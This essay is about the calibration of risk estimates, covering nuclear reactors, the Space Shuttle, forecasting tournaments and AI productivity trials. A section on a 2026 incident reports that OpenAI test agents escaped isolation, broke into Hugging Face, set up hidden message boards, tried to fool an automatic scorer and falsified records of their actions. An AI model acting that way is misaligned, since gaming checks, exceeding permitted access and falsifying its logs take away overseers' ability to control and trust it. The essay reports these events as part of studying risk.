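*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compares forecasters with physicists. It covers the United Nations' 1972 projections of each country's 1985 population, and US government projections of energy production and use in 1990. Each forecast had a low, a middle and a high value. Shlyakhter assumed that the forecasters meant the low-to-high range to contain the truth about 68% of the time, as a range of one standard deviation either side of the middle value would.

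In each of 1983, 1985 and 1987, the government made projections for about 180 parts of the energy sector. In around a quarter of them, the true value was over 100 times as far from the middle value as the forecasters' range allowed. Even after Shlyakhter excluded these cases and 31 countries whose population forecasts had extreme errors, the remaining ranges were far too narrow. The 1987 energy forecasts were somewhat closer to the truth than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the true values fell far outside them just as often. Measurements of how long a free neutron survives showed the same pattern over several decades, with the error bars shrinking along with the errors.

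To describe this, Shlyakhter supposed that the true spread of errors is the stated one multiplied by a random factor $t$ that is never below 1:

$$x\sim N(0,t^2),\qquad t=1+u\,|z|,\qquad z\sim N(0,1)$$

Here $x$ is the error in stated standard deviations, and $u$ measures how overconfident a field is. He found that $u$ is about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy forecasts. To cover 95% of cases, a range then has to be about twice as wide as the bell-curve range for physical measurements, and about four times as wide for the forecasts.

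Shlyakhter proposed using such figures as default safety factors. Suppose the fictional developer's 95% range for its yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Doubling the range's width on a logarithmic scale gives 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and quadrupling it gives 1 in 100 million to 100%. The factor of four may fairly reflect how little forecasters know about new systems, but the resulting range is too wide to be useful. Some psychologists also doubt that a fixed correction can work. In a note published with *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), Jon Baron writes that overconfidence is a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, and that changing how people are asked might help a lot.

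### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk from a nuclear power plant. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in March 1979.

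By then American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years. If the study's figure was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was below 5%, so the accident was surprising but didn't disprove the figure. American reactors have since passed 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. One meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700 for the yearly rate per reactor. Half a century of operation is therefore consistent with both the 1975 estimate and one 20 times as high.

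The worldwide record is longer, but whether it contradicts the 1975 estimate depends on what one counts. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 rate would predict one meltdown. Three accidents at large power plants, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores. At the 1975 rate, five or more independent events would have a 0.4% chance, so counting cores would lead one to reject the estimate. Counting accidents might not, since three or more events would have about an 8% chance. Accidents are the better unit here because one tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. The study also covered American reactors of its own time, which differ greatly from the one at Chernobyl.

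Lewis's group criticised the width of the range, not its centre. Reviewers can make this criticism without waiting for accidents, by checking whether the analysts allowed for incomplete data, shared causes of failure and disagreement about models. AI developers have even less operating experience than the nuclear industry had in 1975, so readers will probably learn more about developers' ranges from this kind of review than from the accident record.

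Individual quotations are poor evidence of overconfidence. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* opens its discussion of overconfidence with a Ukrainian minister who said, two months before Chernobyl, that the odds of a meltdown were "one in 10,000 years". He didn't say whether he meant each reactor or the whole country. He was badly wrong if he meant the country, but the same odds for each reactor imply a meltdown about every 25 years among the world's nearly 400 reactors, which is close to what happened. Plous also quotes him because an accident followed, and nobody collects the reassuring remarks that weren't followed by one.

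### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle provides much clearer evidence because its managers gave a precise figure and it flew often enough to test that figure. According to Plous, NASA's official estimate before the Challenger accident was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Some of its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

Challenger broke up on the Shuttle's 25th mission, in January 1986. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. The loss was therefore almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and had given the other 1% to the engineers', should afterwards have been 90% sure that the engineers were right.

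NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 for the risk of loss per flight. If that risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA's safety analysts re-estimated the risk of each flight using what they had since learned. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If each flight before Challenger had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the first 24 had only an 8% chance of all returning safely. NASA could have seen before the accident that its record was weak evidence of low risk, because 24 successes and no failures give a 95% upper bound of 12% on the risk per flight. The managers' estimate therefore depended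 almost entirely on their engineering argument.

### Forecasts about AI

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity produced one of the few large sets of AI forecasts that researchers have scored. Participants included "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. On AI, participants forecast scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

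| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models explains much of all four outcomes, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of 1 in 500. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the figures allow, the chances would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. But the results amount to one large surprise, which is little evidence about how the same people would do on other subjects.

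On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all the questions, a rule that extended current trends was more accurate than individual forecasters. The group's median was also much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the rule.

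In the same institute's 2025 study of biological risk, experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect that before 2030, but later tests found that a model released in April 2025 had already done it.

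Because the experts had given a separate estimate for that case, readers could replace 0.3% with 1.5% as soon as the test results came out. If the study had published only one number, readers would not have known how much of it depended on the wrong date. The 1.5% has not been checked, and a wrong forecast of when a capability will arrive is weak evidence of how dangerous it will be.

AI's effects can also fall short of forecasts. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted larger savings than the programmers had. Risk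 reports that rely on surveys of how much AI speeds up a company's staff could be similarly misled, since these programmers were wrong even about work they had just finished.

In METR's follow-up trial, returning programmers using newer AI tools took an estimated 18% less time on tasks than they did without AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought the real time saving was probably larger, because some programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. So the forecast of a 24% saving, which was badly wrong in early 2025, might have been about right a year later.

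Warnings about AI misuse have also turned out too gloomy in the short run. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI hadn't given a probability, so its warning can't be counted as a failed forecast. The same is true of officials' warnings about a bird flu pandemic in the 2000s. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that officials who seemed to imply a 70% chance may look alarmist now, but that media coverage never included the probability they had in mind.

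### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident still describes such tests as "conducted in a secure environment".

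OpenAI's safety framework doesn't require an estimate of the probability that such isolation will fail, so there was no range to compare with the outcome. METR had judged a related risk a few months earlier, after its pilot assessment of four companies in February and March. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR thought AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue operations but couldn't make them highly robust to shutdown efforts.

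OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared store of software packages |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the same store |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
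| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, and agents set up a new message board in it |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

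The first half of METR's judgement held up well, but the second half is harder to assess. OpenAI cleared the first message board and closed the routes it knew about, and within days new agents had found other routes and built another board. That is a kind of robustness, but it came from new agents rediscovering old tricks, not from a group of agents surviving a shutdown. Until 19 July, OpenAI wasn't trying to stop the attack, because it didn't know about it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

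On 28 July, after its AI agent breached Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI reported that agents based on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. The July statement was probably true at the time, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that other models hadn't done this. OpenAI could have added how much of the record it had searched and how sure it was that nothing similar would turn up.

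The test results could also have misled a risk assessor. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. An assessor who counted successes, as the fictional developer does, would have found none on those 198 tasks and inferred that the models lacked the skill. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that couldn't succeed looked for ways to cheat, and attacked another company in the process. An upper bound on the success rate gave no information about that risk.

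### What one incident can show

Suppose one assessor had given a 1% chance that a leading developer's agents would break into another company in 2026, and another had given 20%. The break-in favours the second by a factor of 20. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the first assessor was right should now be only 31% sure. But the break-in doesn't prove the first assessor wrong. As Issues in Science and Technology notes, a surprise refutes a forecast only if the forecaster called the event impossible.

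Judging calibration also requires knowing how many assurances held. Suppose five developers each made 40 claims about their safeguards in a year, each with 99% confidence. If that confidence were well calibrated, about two of the 200 claims would fail, and both would probably make the news. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies. Those incidents don't by themselves show that the companies were overconfident, because nobody has counted the tests in which the safeguards worked or recorded how confident the companies were in them. The 700 agents that joined the attack also don't count as 700 separate failures, because they shared one message board and one weak point, much as the three reactors at Fukushima were hit by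 the same tsunami.

The break-in also wasn't a catastrophe as risk reports use the term, so it doesn't contradict a claim that catastrophic risk is low. But it does undermine an assumption that such a claim might rest on, that developers will notice quickly when their agents escape. The agents first got out on 26 May, and the decisive alert came 54 days later. An OpenAI team had seen part of the activity in May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was. If they had stated a range for the risk on 5 July, it would have been too narrow because colleagues had evidence they hadn't seen, and no statistical method corrects for that.

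Even the facts of the incident are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their actions. Anyone who scores a forecast against an incident like this should treat the number of agents involved as an estimate too.

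### How Anthropic's ratings changed

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in a report published on 14 August, less than a month after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web quotes the company's reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". This doesn't single out Hugging Face, and Anthropic had also had incidents with its own models. Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a review of the draft that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and the company published.

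Raising the rating was a reasonable response to another company's accident. If one developer's isolation fails in a way its staff hadn't foreseen, other developers with similar systems should be less sure of their own.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that two of the company's four ratings went up, neither above "low". One increase corrected February's rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because the filters had been off for contractors. The Next Web reports that the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

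Anthropic then used a model to search those exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. With a sample that small, as many as 34 of the 378 exercise transcripts could still have been concerning, at the 95% confidence level. The search would also have missed any misuse that the model didn't flag.

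Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it still corrected the rating because a rating describes what the company had reason to believe as well as what happened. It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".
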